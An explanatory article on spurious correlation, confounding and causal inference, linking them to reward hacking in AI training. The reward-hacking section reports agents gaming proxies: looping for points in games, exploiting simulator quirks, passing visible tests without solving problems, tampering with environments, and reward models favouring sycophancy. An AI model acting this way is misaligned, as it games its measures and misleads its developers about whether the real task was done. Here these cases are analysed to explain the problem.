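# Spurious correlation and reward hacking: why patterns found in large datasets may not reflect causes

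## Prediction, intervention and reward: the basic ideas

A spurious correlation is an association in a dataset that does not come from one variable causing the other. For instance, ice-cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both. Such an association can still be useful for forecasting, since high ice-cream sales suggest that drownings are more likely that day. It fails as a basis for intervention, because closing the ice-cream stands would not prevent drownings.

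Developers often train an artificial intelligence system by scoring its behaviour numerically and adjusting the system until the score is high. Sometimes the system scores high but does badly on the goal its designers had in mind, a problem called reward hacking. Statisticians worried about spurious correlation long before anyone trained such systems, but the two problems often share a cause. A number that tracked something valuable in past records stops tracking it once a person or a program sets out to change the number.

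### How a model learns to predict

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will die. It collects the records of past patients, each with some inputs (age, blood pressure, medicines) and a label (whether the patient died). A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, from a handful in a simple regression to billions in a large neural network. Training compares the formula's predictions with the labels, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Training does not depend on why an input is associated with a label. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) argue in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that this makes prediction easy to automate. Once experts have picked the inputs and the outcome, prediction needs only a large dataset, an algorithm that maps inputs to outcomes, and a measure of how well the mapping does.

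Low error on the training records is weak evidence that a model will predict well for new patients. A lookup table of every past patient's fate would make no errors on those records but would be useless for the next patient. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure produces. They therefore keep some cases out of training and score the model on these held-out data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Developers should also compare the model's score with that of a simple baseline, a deliberately crude predictor that a complex model should beat, such as the average death rate in the training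 records.

Held-out data are good for detecting chance findings. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, calculate that an analyst who runs 100 independent tests of nonexistent effects at the usual 5% threshold has a 99.4% chance of at least one "significant" result. Most such results disappear in records not used in the search, provided the analyst does not repeatedly use the same held-out records to choose among models. But held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so any association that the source produces will appear in both.

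A non-causal association can come from a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate, as hot weather does with ice cream sales and drownings. It can also come from selection bias, where the association arises from, or changes with, which cases entered the data. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates selection bias with the phone apps that collected covid-19 data from volunteers. Suppose that people who exercise little and people with symptoms are both more likely to use the app. Active people who use it are then unusually likely to have joined because of symptoms, so exercise will be positively correlated with infection among app users even if it has no effect on infection. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

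The standard example of how a model uses such patterns comes from image recognition. Photos mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model trained to tell the animals apart can do well by using the background. Researchers call the background a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the task is about. If the model is then shown a cow on a beach, it may well answer "camel". The beach photo is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use.

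### A drug that seems to kill

The problem is clearer in medicine, where people use predictions to decide what to do. Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Its doctors give a certain drug to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 120 | 30% |
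| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 10% |

The drug helps both groups. But suppose the records omit severity. Of the 500 treated patients, 125 died (25%), compared with 80 of the 500 untreated patients (16%), so the drug appears to raise the death rate by nine percentage points.

Severity is the confounder because it makes doctors more likely to prescribe the drug and patients more likely to die. Four in five treated patients are severe cases, against one in five untreated patients, so comparing the two groups mostly compares severe cases with mild ones. If all 1,000 patients received the drug, 150 of the 500 severe patients and 25 of the 500 mild ones would die, a death rate of 17.5%. If none received it, 200 severe and 50 mild patients would die, a rate of 25%. The drug would therefore prevent 75 deaths per 1,000 patients.

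A model with the drug as its only input would predict a 25% risk of death for treated patients and 16% for untreated ones. For held-out patients from the same hospital, these predictions are accurate within sampling noise and better than predicting the baseline of 20.5% for everyone. Testing on more such patients would reveal no fault. But a doctor who mistook the drug's coefficient (the number in the formula that carries the drug's contribution) for its effect would stop prescribing the drug and expect 16% of patients to die, when 25% would. Sosa and Betancourt call this kind of error target substitution. An AI system makes this error when it is asked whether a treatment reduces mortality but fits a predictive model and reports the treatment's coefficient, which answers an easier question.

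Researchers in New Zealand used the records of over 400,000 people to build PREDICT, a model that estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, and the model estimated her risk at 11%. When they changed the medication entry to "no" and kept everything else the same, the estimate fell to 8%. This difference does not show that she should stop taking the medication. Past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model did not include as an input, had probably led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also damaged patients' hearts.

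In the invented hospital, adding severity to the inputs corrects the drug's coefficient. But adding inputs does not always help. A British analysis of over 17 million adults found a lower risk of death from covid-19 among current smokers. Its model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it was in effect comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally bad lungs. This probably hid part of the harm that smoking does. The analysts had warned against interpreting the result causally, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, policy-makers at first did so, and France almost excluded smokers from its measures to protect vulnerable people.

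### Seeing and doing

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, explains the difference as one between seeing and doing, in a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(death | drug) is the share of deaths among patients who, as it happens, got the drug. P(death | do(drug)) is the share there would be if someone gave the drug to everyone, whatever the doctors would otherwise have decided. The do( ) marks an intervention: setting a variable from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of observing the value it takes. In the hospital the two quantities use the same death rates and differ only in how they weight severe and mild cases:

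- seeing: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%
- doing: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

The first line uses the mix of patients whom doctors chose to treat, and the second uses the mix in the whole hospital. If the hospital assigned the drug by coin toss, the two mixes would be the same and the true rates, 17.5% and 25%, would appear directly in the records. Randomised trials work this way, and they need no prior knowledge of what causes what. An analyst who has only the doctors' records must get that knowledge from another source, and formal results on identifying causes show exactly why.

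A model's advice therefore needs a different test from its predictions on held-out data. To check whether the model can predict the effects of actions, we need to compare its forecast of an intervention's result with the actual result, which the model must not have seen.

A prediction model used to guide treatment can harm patients without becoming less accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example with realistic medical assumptions. A cancer centre wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy and decides to keep it for the patients with the longest expected survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so these patients lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have gained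 most now die even earlier, and the model separates the two groups better than before. Using a prediction model to decide treatment is itself an intervention, and the model's accuracy, before or after, does not show whether that intervention helped.

### From predictions to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. Designers can rarely reward what they care about. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes the dungeon game NetHack, where winning is so rare that rewarding it alone would teach an agent nothing. Developers therefore commonly reward the game score, which rises as the agent kills monsters, collects gold and descends levels. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. In a 2021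 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring high on a proxy reward while doing badly on the goal it was meant to represent.

For many tasks nobody can write down even a proxy, so developers learn one from data. People compare two pieces of behaviour, or two answers from a chatbot, and pick the better one. A reward model is trained on these judgements to score another model's outputs. In the usual method, the probability that people prefer B to A depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if B scores one point higher. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the other model to produce outputs that score well.

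The reward model is thus a predictor like the hospital's, fitted to past records and scored on held-out ones. Suppose the hospital turned its drug-only model into a reward and let a program decide who gets the drug so as to minimise predicted deaths. The program would withhold the drug from everyone. The predicted death rate would fall from 20.5% to 16%, but the actual rate would rise to 25%. The model was accurate under the doctors' old prescribing habits. Those habits correspond to the base policy, which is the behaviour before optimisation, under which someone chose or learned the proxy. Optimising a score built from a pattern is an intervention, just as acting on the pattern directly is. Here it would change who gets the drug, so the model's predictions would no longer be accurate.

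*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this failure in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. The reward model picked the better of two attempts in 97.6% of held-out pairs. But nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the model had learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored better than one at the lips. The robot trained on this reward succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for one trained on the true reward, yet the learned reward scored the worse robot more than twice as high.

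Language models provide more ordinary examples of the same kind of pattern. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) lists answer length and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, among the features that correlate with people's preferences without making an answer good. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes reward models' reliance on such features as a primary cause of reward hacking.

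Spurious correlation is not the only cause of reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues describe a battle simulation based on the game StarCraft II in which designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy shields. Some of the shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and shot them again. The flaw was in the designers' rule, and no dataset was involved. In a hide-and-seek game, the rule was fine, but a quirk of the physics simulator let the seekers "surf" on top of boxes and over the hiders' walls. Better causal inference would not have prevented this, because the simulator itself needed fixing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, likewise distinguishes the exploitation of learned rewards from the exploitation of tests, as when a program passes the visible test cases without solving the problem, and from tampering with the environment in which the program runs.

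Spurious correlation and reward hacking can overlap. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. Their agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players. Although the score was hand-written, the mistake resembles the one in the hospital example, because the researchers relied on a link between score and racing that held for people who were trying to race.

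### What "spurious" means

Machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious" loosely. Bell and Wang sorted 287 papers by how they defined a spurious correlation, placing some in more than one category. Only 4% defined it in causal terms, while 44% described it as a correlation that does not carry over to unseen data, 36% as one that is irrelevant to the task, 28% as one that does harm, and 18% as one that a human would not use.

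A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. The height of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon affects both. Neither causes the other, but the pattern is stable and a forecaster could use it. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups are a stable sign of abuse, but a filter that relied on them would censor harmless posts, as Bell and Wang noted in an earlier version, *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (2024). A system that reads scans better than doctors may have to use features that no doctor would use.

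Here "spurious" has its statistical sense, meaning that the association does not come from one variable causing the other. Such an association can therefore fail under intervention or in new conditions, but whether a particular one does has to be checked with evidence.

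## Theory: why data alone cannot identify a cause

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, argued that very large datasets had made scientific theory unnecessary: "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". On this view, an algorithm can find that two quantities move together, and people can act on the pattern without asking why it exists. In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) tried to refute Anderson's essay mathematically.

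Whether Anderson was right depends on where a correlation comes from. Recording more cases removes correlations that arise by chance, but not those that come from a confounder or from selection, and it does not show which of two correlated variables causes the other. When several patterns fit the data equally well, a learning algorithm may also pick one that is a shortcut.

### Chance

If an outcome is recorded for 100 people alongside 10,000 columns of random numbers, the correlations between the outcome and the columns will scatter around zero. Their standard deviation will be about 1/√n, where n is the number of people, so 0.1 here. A 5% significance test flags correlations beyond about ±0.2, and about 500 of the columns will pass it by chance. The strongest correlation will typically be just under 0.4, which researchers in many fields would consider a respectable finding.

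With 10,000 people, the scatter falls to 0.01 and the strongest chance correlation to about 0.04. A real correlation of 0.2, which the noise would have hidden in the small sample, now stands out. But about 500 noise columns still pass the 5% significance test, because its threshold shrinks along with the scatter.

Large datasets also tend to have more columns. With 100 cases, going from 10,000 noise columns to a million raises the strongest correlation only to about 0.47 but multiplies the number of false findings by 100, to 50,000. An analyst who correlates 10,000 variables with one another, instead of with a single outcome, runs about 50 million tests. If the data are noise, about 2.5 million of those tests will be significant.

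The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5%, but it also misses many real ones. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed the less strict goal of controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all reported findings.

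Their procedure uses p-values. A p-value is the probability that noise alone would give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one, so a noise variable has a p-value below t with probability t. Among m tests, at most about m × t noise variables should pass a threshold of t. If k variables pass, the false share is about m × t / k. The analyst picks the most lenient threshold that keeps this estimate at or below the chosen rate. To find it, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the chosen rate, and reports the first k variables.

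Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 variables really do correlate with the outcome, at 0.4, and the analyst has 100 cases. The three rules then give roughly these results:

| Rule | p-value threshold | Real variables found | Noise variables found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected 5% test | 0.05 | 99 | 495 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 0.0009 | 80 | 9 |
| Bonferroni correction at 5% | 0.000005 | 35 | almost always 0 |

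The guarantee holds only if every test is counted and the tests do not depend on each other in certain ways. It also applies only to whether a correlation exists, not to whether it is causal. A "false discovery" here is a variable reported as correlated with the outcome when it is not. The hospital drug that seemed to kill patients would therefore count as a true discovery, because its use was correlated with death.

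Choosing among prediction models is a form of multiple testing. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares it to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. A large field probably includes some good archers, but if it also includes enough poor ones, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. The risk of choosing a poor model this way depends less on the number of candidates than on how much they differ, because near-identical models do well by luck on the same data.

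All these calculations assume independent cases, and data recorded over time often break that assumption. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hamzi, Clausel et al., 2026) reproduces a chart in which Neptune's distance from the Sun tracks burglary rates. Any two steady trends correlate strongly, so taking readings daily instead of yearly adds almost no evidence. In the paper's simulations, false positives were far more common among smooth, simple series than among rough or chaotic ones. The paper recommends first checking that the series do not drift, then reporting both the correlation and how well the two series compress, because a match between two complicated series is less likely to arise by chance. This is a sensible guard against coincidence, but it does not rule out a common cause, which can drive complicated series as easily as simple ones.

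The 1/√n rule can also fail when extreme values are frequent, as they are in financial markets. More data still reduces chance error in such cases, but more slowly. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, estimate that halving the error in a statistic dominated by rare extremes could take 256 times as much data, instead of the usual four.

### Patterns that size alone guarantees

Calude and Longo's argument starts from Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about patterns that no arrangement can avoid, rather than from probability. In the string 01100110, no three equally spaced positions hold the same digit. Adding a ninth digit always creates such a triple, at positions 1, 5 and 9 if the digit is 0, or at positions 3, 6 and 9 if it is 1. All 512 binary strings of length nine contain such a triple. Van der Waerden's theorem generalises this. For any finite set of symbols and any number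 k, every sufficiently long string contains k equally spaced copies of the same symbol.

Ramsey's theorem gives a similar result for relations. Among any six people, either three have all met each other or three are all strangers. More generally, suppose an analyst sorts all the pairs of records in a database into a fixed number of types. If the database is large enough, it must contain a subset of any given size in which every pair has the same type. The analyst might mistake this regularity for a law, although it would also appear in a table of coin tosses.

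Calude and Longo then define a spurious correlation very narrowly, as one that appears in a randomly generated database. They show that nearly all long strings are random in the sense that no program can compress them much. From this they conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations in big databases are spurious.

The theorems are correct, but they prove little about practice. The patterns they guarantee are tiny. A binary string must have 1,132 digits before it is guaranteed to contain six equally spaced identical digits, and a random string of that length contains about 4,000 such sets on average. For longer patterns, the proven upper bounds on the required length are towers of exponentials. Chance therefore produces these patterns long before Ramsey theory guarantees them, and the usual corrections for chance already account for them.

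Pawliuk and Waddell (2018), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, compared the guaranteed minimum of patterns with the amount found in real data. They took the records of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 votes in 1984 and called two members similar if they differed on at most a chosen number of votes. In any large network of this kind, at least about a quarter of all trios must be uniform, meaning that the three members are all similar to each other or all dissimilar. Deciding by coin toss whether each pair is similar also makes about a quarter of trios uniform, so real structure should raise the share above that. With a cut-off of five votes, 59% of the trios were uniform.

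The cut-off can produce part of such an excess. If a share p of pairs count as similar, a share p³ + (1 − p)³ of the trios would be uniform by chance, and this approaches 100% when nearly all pairs are similar or nearly none are. A fair test compares the data with a random network that has the same share of similar pairs.

A deeper problem with Calude and Longo's second step is that it treats every possible database as equally likely, and their own example shows why this is wrong. They report that good compression software shrinks files by 13.6% on average. They also calculate that a random string of 2,048 digits has a probability below 10⁻⁸² of shrinking that much, so ordinary files are not like random strings.

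Other writers have relied on the argument anyway. Succi and Coveney take it to show that the ratio of true to false correlations falls steeply as data grow. Olivier applies it to forensic science, warning that a pattern in a large database may reflect the database's size more than the case in court. The warning is reasonable, but multiple testing alone justifies it, and held-out data will usually show that such a pattern is spurious.

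### Confounding and selection

Neither a larger sample nor held-out data reveals a confounder. Suppose a hidden variable Z affects both X and Y, each of which equals Z plus independent noise with the same spread as Z. X has no effect on Y, but their correlation is 0.5. Increasing the sample from 100 cases to a million reduces the standard error of the estimated correlation from 0.075 to 0.00075, but does not show that the causal effect is zero. A random half held out from the million cases would again give a correlation of about 0.5.

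Selection can also create a correlation between variables that don't affect each other. For example, a college might admit only applicants whose test score and athletics rating add up to more than the average. Even if the two are independent among all applicants, they will have a correlation of about −0.47 among admitted students (if both follow a bell curve with the same spread), because a weak athlete could only get in with a high score. The correlation will also appear in any random split of the student records and in records from later years. Adding the records of rejected applicants would remove it. The analyst therefore needs the missing rows, whereas correcting for a confounder requires an extra column containing the measurements of Z.

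A small amount of selection bias can make a very large sample no more accurate than a small random one. Succi and Coveney cite the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, who derived an exact formula for the error of an average. The error, in standard deviations, is r × √((1 − f)/f), where f is the fraction of the population in the dataset and r is the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity being averaged. If a dataset covers 2 million people out of 200 million and r is 0.005, the error is about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly what one would expect from a random sample of 400 people.

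### One dataset, several causal explanations

Data can also fail to show which of two variables affects the other. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth was slower in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of GDP, and politicians in the United States and Europe cited the result in debates about public debt. As Calude and Longo recount, critics replied that slow growth might cause high debt instead. The result also failed to replicate, but by then it had affected policy.

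A small example shows why more data of the same kind cannot settle such a dispute. Let X and Y be yes-or-no variables. Both are "yes" in 40% of cases, both are "no" in 40%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 10%. At least three mechanisms produce exactly these frequencies:

- X causes Y. A coin toss sets X, and Y copies X 80% of the time.
- Y causes X. A coin toss sets Y, and X copies Y 80% of the time.
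- Neither causes the other. X and Y each copy a hidden coin toss, independently, about 88.7% of the time.

If someone forces X to be "yes", Y will be "yes" 80% of the time under the first mechanism and 50% of the time under the other two. The two causal directions always fit the data equally well, because any joint distribution factors both ways: P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

Statisticians call two causal structures Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among the variables. With three variables, the chain X → Z → Y, the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y are all Markov equivalent. In each, X and Y are correlated but become independent among cases with the same Z. In the structure X → Z ← Y, however, X and Y are independent overall and become correlated among cases with the same Z, as happened with the college's admitted students. So observational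 data can rule out some structures if the analyst assumes that an observed independence reflects the structure and not two effects that happen to cancel.

A lack of correlation does not rule out an effect either. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, construct a treatment that works but has no correlation with recovery. Two hidden coin tosses determine whether each patient takes the treatment and how they respond to it. Patients take the treatment if their two coins match, and otherwise do not. Those whose first coin is heads recover with or without it. Those with tails first and heads second would recover if treated, but their coins do not match, so they never take it. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones therefore recover, but three quarters would recover if everyone took the treatment.

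### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. They describe the world with a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and of unobserved background factors that follow some probability distribution. Such a model determines the answers to questions on three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

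A level "collapses" into the one below if every model that matches the true model on the lower level also matches it on the higher level. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, this almost never happens. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

Observational data alone never determine what would happen if we forced a variable to change, whatever the true model is. If the true model contains causal effects that show up as correlations, we can build a rival model in which a single hidden factor sets all the variables at once. The rival reproduces every observable frequency, but forcing one of its variables to change never affects another. If the true model has no causal effects, we can add some without changing the frequencies, as in the coin-matching example.

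Experiments also cannot always show what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half of the patients recover and half die, both with a treatment and without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. The trial's results are the same in both cases, but a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case and would have lived untreated in the second.

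The theorem rules out computing effects from observational data alone, but such data can still narrow the possibilities. In the yes-or-no example, X was already "yes" in half of the cases, so forcing it to be "yes" would change nothing for them. Y is "yes" in 40% of all cases from this half and "no" in the other 10%. The data don't show what Y would be in the remaining half if X were forced to be "yes". Y would therefore be "yes" in between 40% and 90% of all cases, and a bigger sample cannot shrink this range.

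Shrinking it takes assumptions or experiments. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise note that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Fokoué sets out several standard assumptions and what analysts can do with each.

If the analyst has measured every confounder z, then P(y | do(x)) is the sum over z of P(y | x, z) P(z). This calculation gave 17.5% for the hospital drug. It assumed that severity was the only confounder, which the analyst cannot confirm from the data.

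An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no cause with the outcome. Suppose a clinic sends reminder letters to a random half of its patients. The letters raise the share who take a treatment from 20% to 60%, and the recovery rate from 50% to 58%. If the letters work only through the treatment, the 8-point gain comes from the extra 40% who took it, so the treatment raised recovery among them by 8/40, or 20 percentage points. Hidden differences between patients who do and do not take the treatment don't bias this estimate, but it is wrong if the letters also helped some patients recover by prompting them to eat better.

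Double machine learning helps when there are many confounders. The analyst trains one model to predict the treatment from the confounders and another to predict the outcome from them, then estimates the effect by comparing what remains unexplained in the outcome with what remains unexplained in the treatment. The bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two errors of around 10% leave a bias of only around 1%. The method still assumes that the confounders are among the inputs.

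Fokoué also concludes that virtually all current language models are "provably restricted" to the level of seeing, because they learn only from observational data. This conclusion goes further than the theorem supports. A table of who took a drug and who died contains no interventions, but text can include the published results of randomised trials, from which a language model can learn what happened when researchers assigned the drug at random. Experiments are needed to show how well it handles interventions that nobody has written about.

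### Which model training selects

Infinitely many functions can fit the same training set, and they may also do equally well on held-out data from the same source yet behave differently in new conditions. Researchers call this underspecification. For example, a linear model might learn to tell cows from camels using photos in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Cows are labeled +1 and camels −1. The animal's shape gives a signal of +1 or −1, and the background gives a stronger signal of +3 or −3, both with a sign that always matches the label. The model predicts a × shape + b × background, which equals the label in every photo whenever a + 3b = 1. It can therefore use only the shape (a = 1, b = 0) or only the background (a = 0, b = 1/3) and score 100% on held-out photos either way.

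Which solution the model reaches depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent, the usual one, adjusts each weight in proportion to how strongly it affects the error. If both weights start at zero, it ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, so the background supplies 90% of the prediction. For a cow on sand, the model outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and classifies the cow as a camel. Adding a million photos from the same source would not change the weights.

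Neural network training tends to favour features that are simple to compute, which is known as simplicity bias. A network may learn a patch of colour before a complicated outline, and once the colour has brought the training error close to zero, little error remains to drive the learning of the outline. Hamzi and colleagues point out that simple patterns are much more common in natural data than in coin tosses, so a learner that prefers them will often predict new cases well. But this preference does harm when the simplest pattern is a shortcut.

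Photos of cows on sand would break the tie, so more varied data can help even when more of the same data would not. But variety does not always remove the shortcut. Suppose a model can identify the animal's shape correctly in only 80% of photos from some source, while the background matches the label in 95% of them, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The most accurate predictor for that source follows the background whenever the two disagree. This happens even with unlimited data and an unbiased learner, which is why some training methods are designed to find features whose link to the label stays the same across sources.

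### When prediction is enough

Anderson's claim holds up best where acting on a prediction does not change the thing predicted, as in hurricane forecasting. Models that Google DeepMind and other developers have trained on past weather can predict a storm's path several days ahead.

People may board up windows and leave town because of a forecast of a storm's path, but their actions don't change the path. The link between today's weather and the storm's position in three days is therefore the same whether or not anyone acts on the forecast, and a model can use that link without representing what causes what. A forecast of deaths from the storm would be different, because evacuations change the number of deaths.

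The success of such models also weakens one part of Calude and Longo's case. They argued that nobody can reliably predict by analogy with the past, because a system with many variables takes too long to return to a state close to an earlier one. In their example, 100 numbered balls start in one urn, and each second one ball moves between that urn and another. On average, the balls take about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds to return to their starting arrangement, around 3 × 10¹² times the age of the universe. A 2012 paper they quote gives weather forecasting as an example where predictions from observations alone soon become problematic.

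The arithmetic is right for a method that waits for the same state to recur. But a trained model can learn how nearby parts of the atmosphere affect each other, and combine what it has learned to predict weather it has never seen. AI weather models still depend on theory, because they usually learn from reconstructions of past weather that physical simulations helped to produce. Calude and Longo accept that prediction can succeed without causal knowledge. Some astronomers could reliably predict solar eclipses by about the year 1200, centuries before Newton.

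### What a robust agent must know

An agent that must choose well under many different interventions needs more than a forecaster, which only has to cope with the conditions that actually arise. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether such an agent has to learn causes, or whether a neural network's other inductive biases might be enough. They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's average payoff falls below the best policy's. Each intervention changes a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. The agent is told which intervention has occurred. They also allow mixtures of interventions, in which one change happens with some probability and another happens otherwise.

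They prove that, for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, an observer who knows the optimal policy under every such shift can reconstruct the full causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The observer does this by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision.

In the yes-or-no example, suppose an agent bets on whether Y is "yes", winning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and cannot see X or Y. With probability q someone forces X to be "yes", and otherwise someone forces Y to be "no". If X causes Y, then Y is "yes" with probability 0.8q, so the best bet switches from "no" to "yes" when q passes 0.625. If Y causes X, the probability is 0.5q, so betting "yes" is never strictly better. An observer who watches where the agent switches can therefore tell apart two mechanisms that fit the same observational data. The observer can also calculate the size of the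 effect from the switching point, since 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

An observer can learn only an approximate causal model from an imperfect agent. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the observer's estimate of the effect will lie between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt show that, in general, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

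This result counts against Anderson, because it implies that correlations alone are not enough for robust action. If the training data do not settle the causal direction between X and Y, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under all these shifts, however large the network or the dataset. But the result also counts against the idea that systems trained on data can never acquire causal knowledge, because a system that adapted to every such shift would have to have that knowledge, whatever its architecture.

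However, the agent must do well under shifts to every relevant variable, and the original theorems cover only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents robust to fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model. They also note that changes in selection do not fit naturally into their framework. An agent has "learned" a causal model in this sense if someone could extract the model from its choices, even if the agent does not store or use anything like a causal diagram.

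Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which the agent's actions affect the environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires low regret only on average instead of in the worst case, and still recovers the effects of actions, but not what would have happened otherwise. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that pursues many long-term goals in one fixed environment must know how its actions change that environment, but not how the environment's variables affect each other. Coping with changes to the environment itself requires strictly more knowledge.

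## Experiments in which the true mechanism is known

The full causal mechanism behind most real datasets is unknown, so researchers cannot check whether a model has learned it. Some therefore build their own data. They add a spurious correlation of known strength and later reverse it, or they simulate a world that obeys a known law and compare the trained model with that law.

### Planted shortcuts

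In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9) in a standard collection of handwritten digits. They flipped a random quarter of the labels, so even a perfect reader of digits would score only 75%. They then coloured every digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of one set of training images, in 90% of another, and in only 10% of the test images. An ordinary neural network scored 87.4% under the training conditions and 17.1% on the test images, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network given only grey digits scored 73.0% on the test.

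The first network made no statistical mistake, since colour predicted the training labels better than shape did.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The species alone determined the label, so a network could in principle score 100% while ignoring the background. Their network scored 97.3% on test photos with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

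Of the 4,795 training photos, 56 showed a waterbird on land. The network classified even the rarest training photos correctly, which suggests that it had memorised exceptions instead of learning to recognise the birds. After one pass through the training photos, it scored 93.8% on average but only 6.7% on the worst combination of bird and background. Simplicity bias would produce this pattern if the background is easier to learn than the bird.

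### Traces that people cannot see

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for signals that are harder to see than a green digit or a lake. They studied 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They saved photos at six levels of JPEG compression and trained a simple classifier to identify the level from an encoder's output. With some encoders, the classifier was right over 80% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

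The encoders also picked up traces of the camera. The researchers covered the central 95% of each photo, which hid almost all of its subject. With encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, a classifier could still identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and more than 30% with some of these encoders, compared with 11% by chance.

These traces can interfere with recognition. Ramos's team photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each encoder to search for one photo of a pair given the other. One encoder almost always succeeded when the other photos in the collection came from a different type of camera than the search photo. When they came from the same type, its success rate fell below 85%, because photos of the wrong scene shared the search photo's camera traces.

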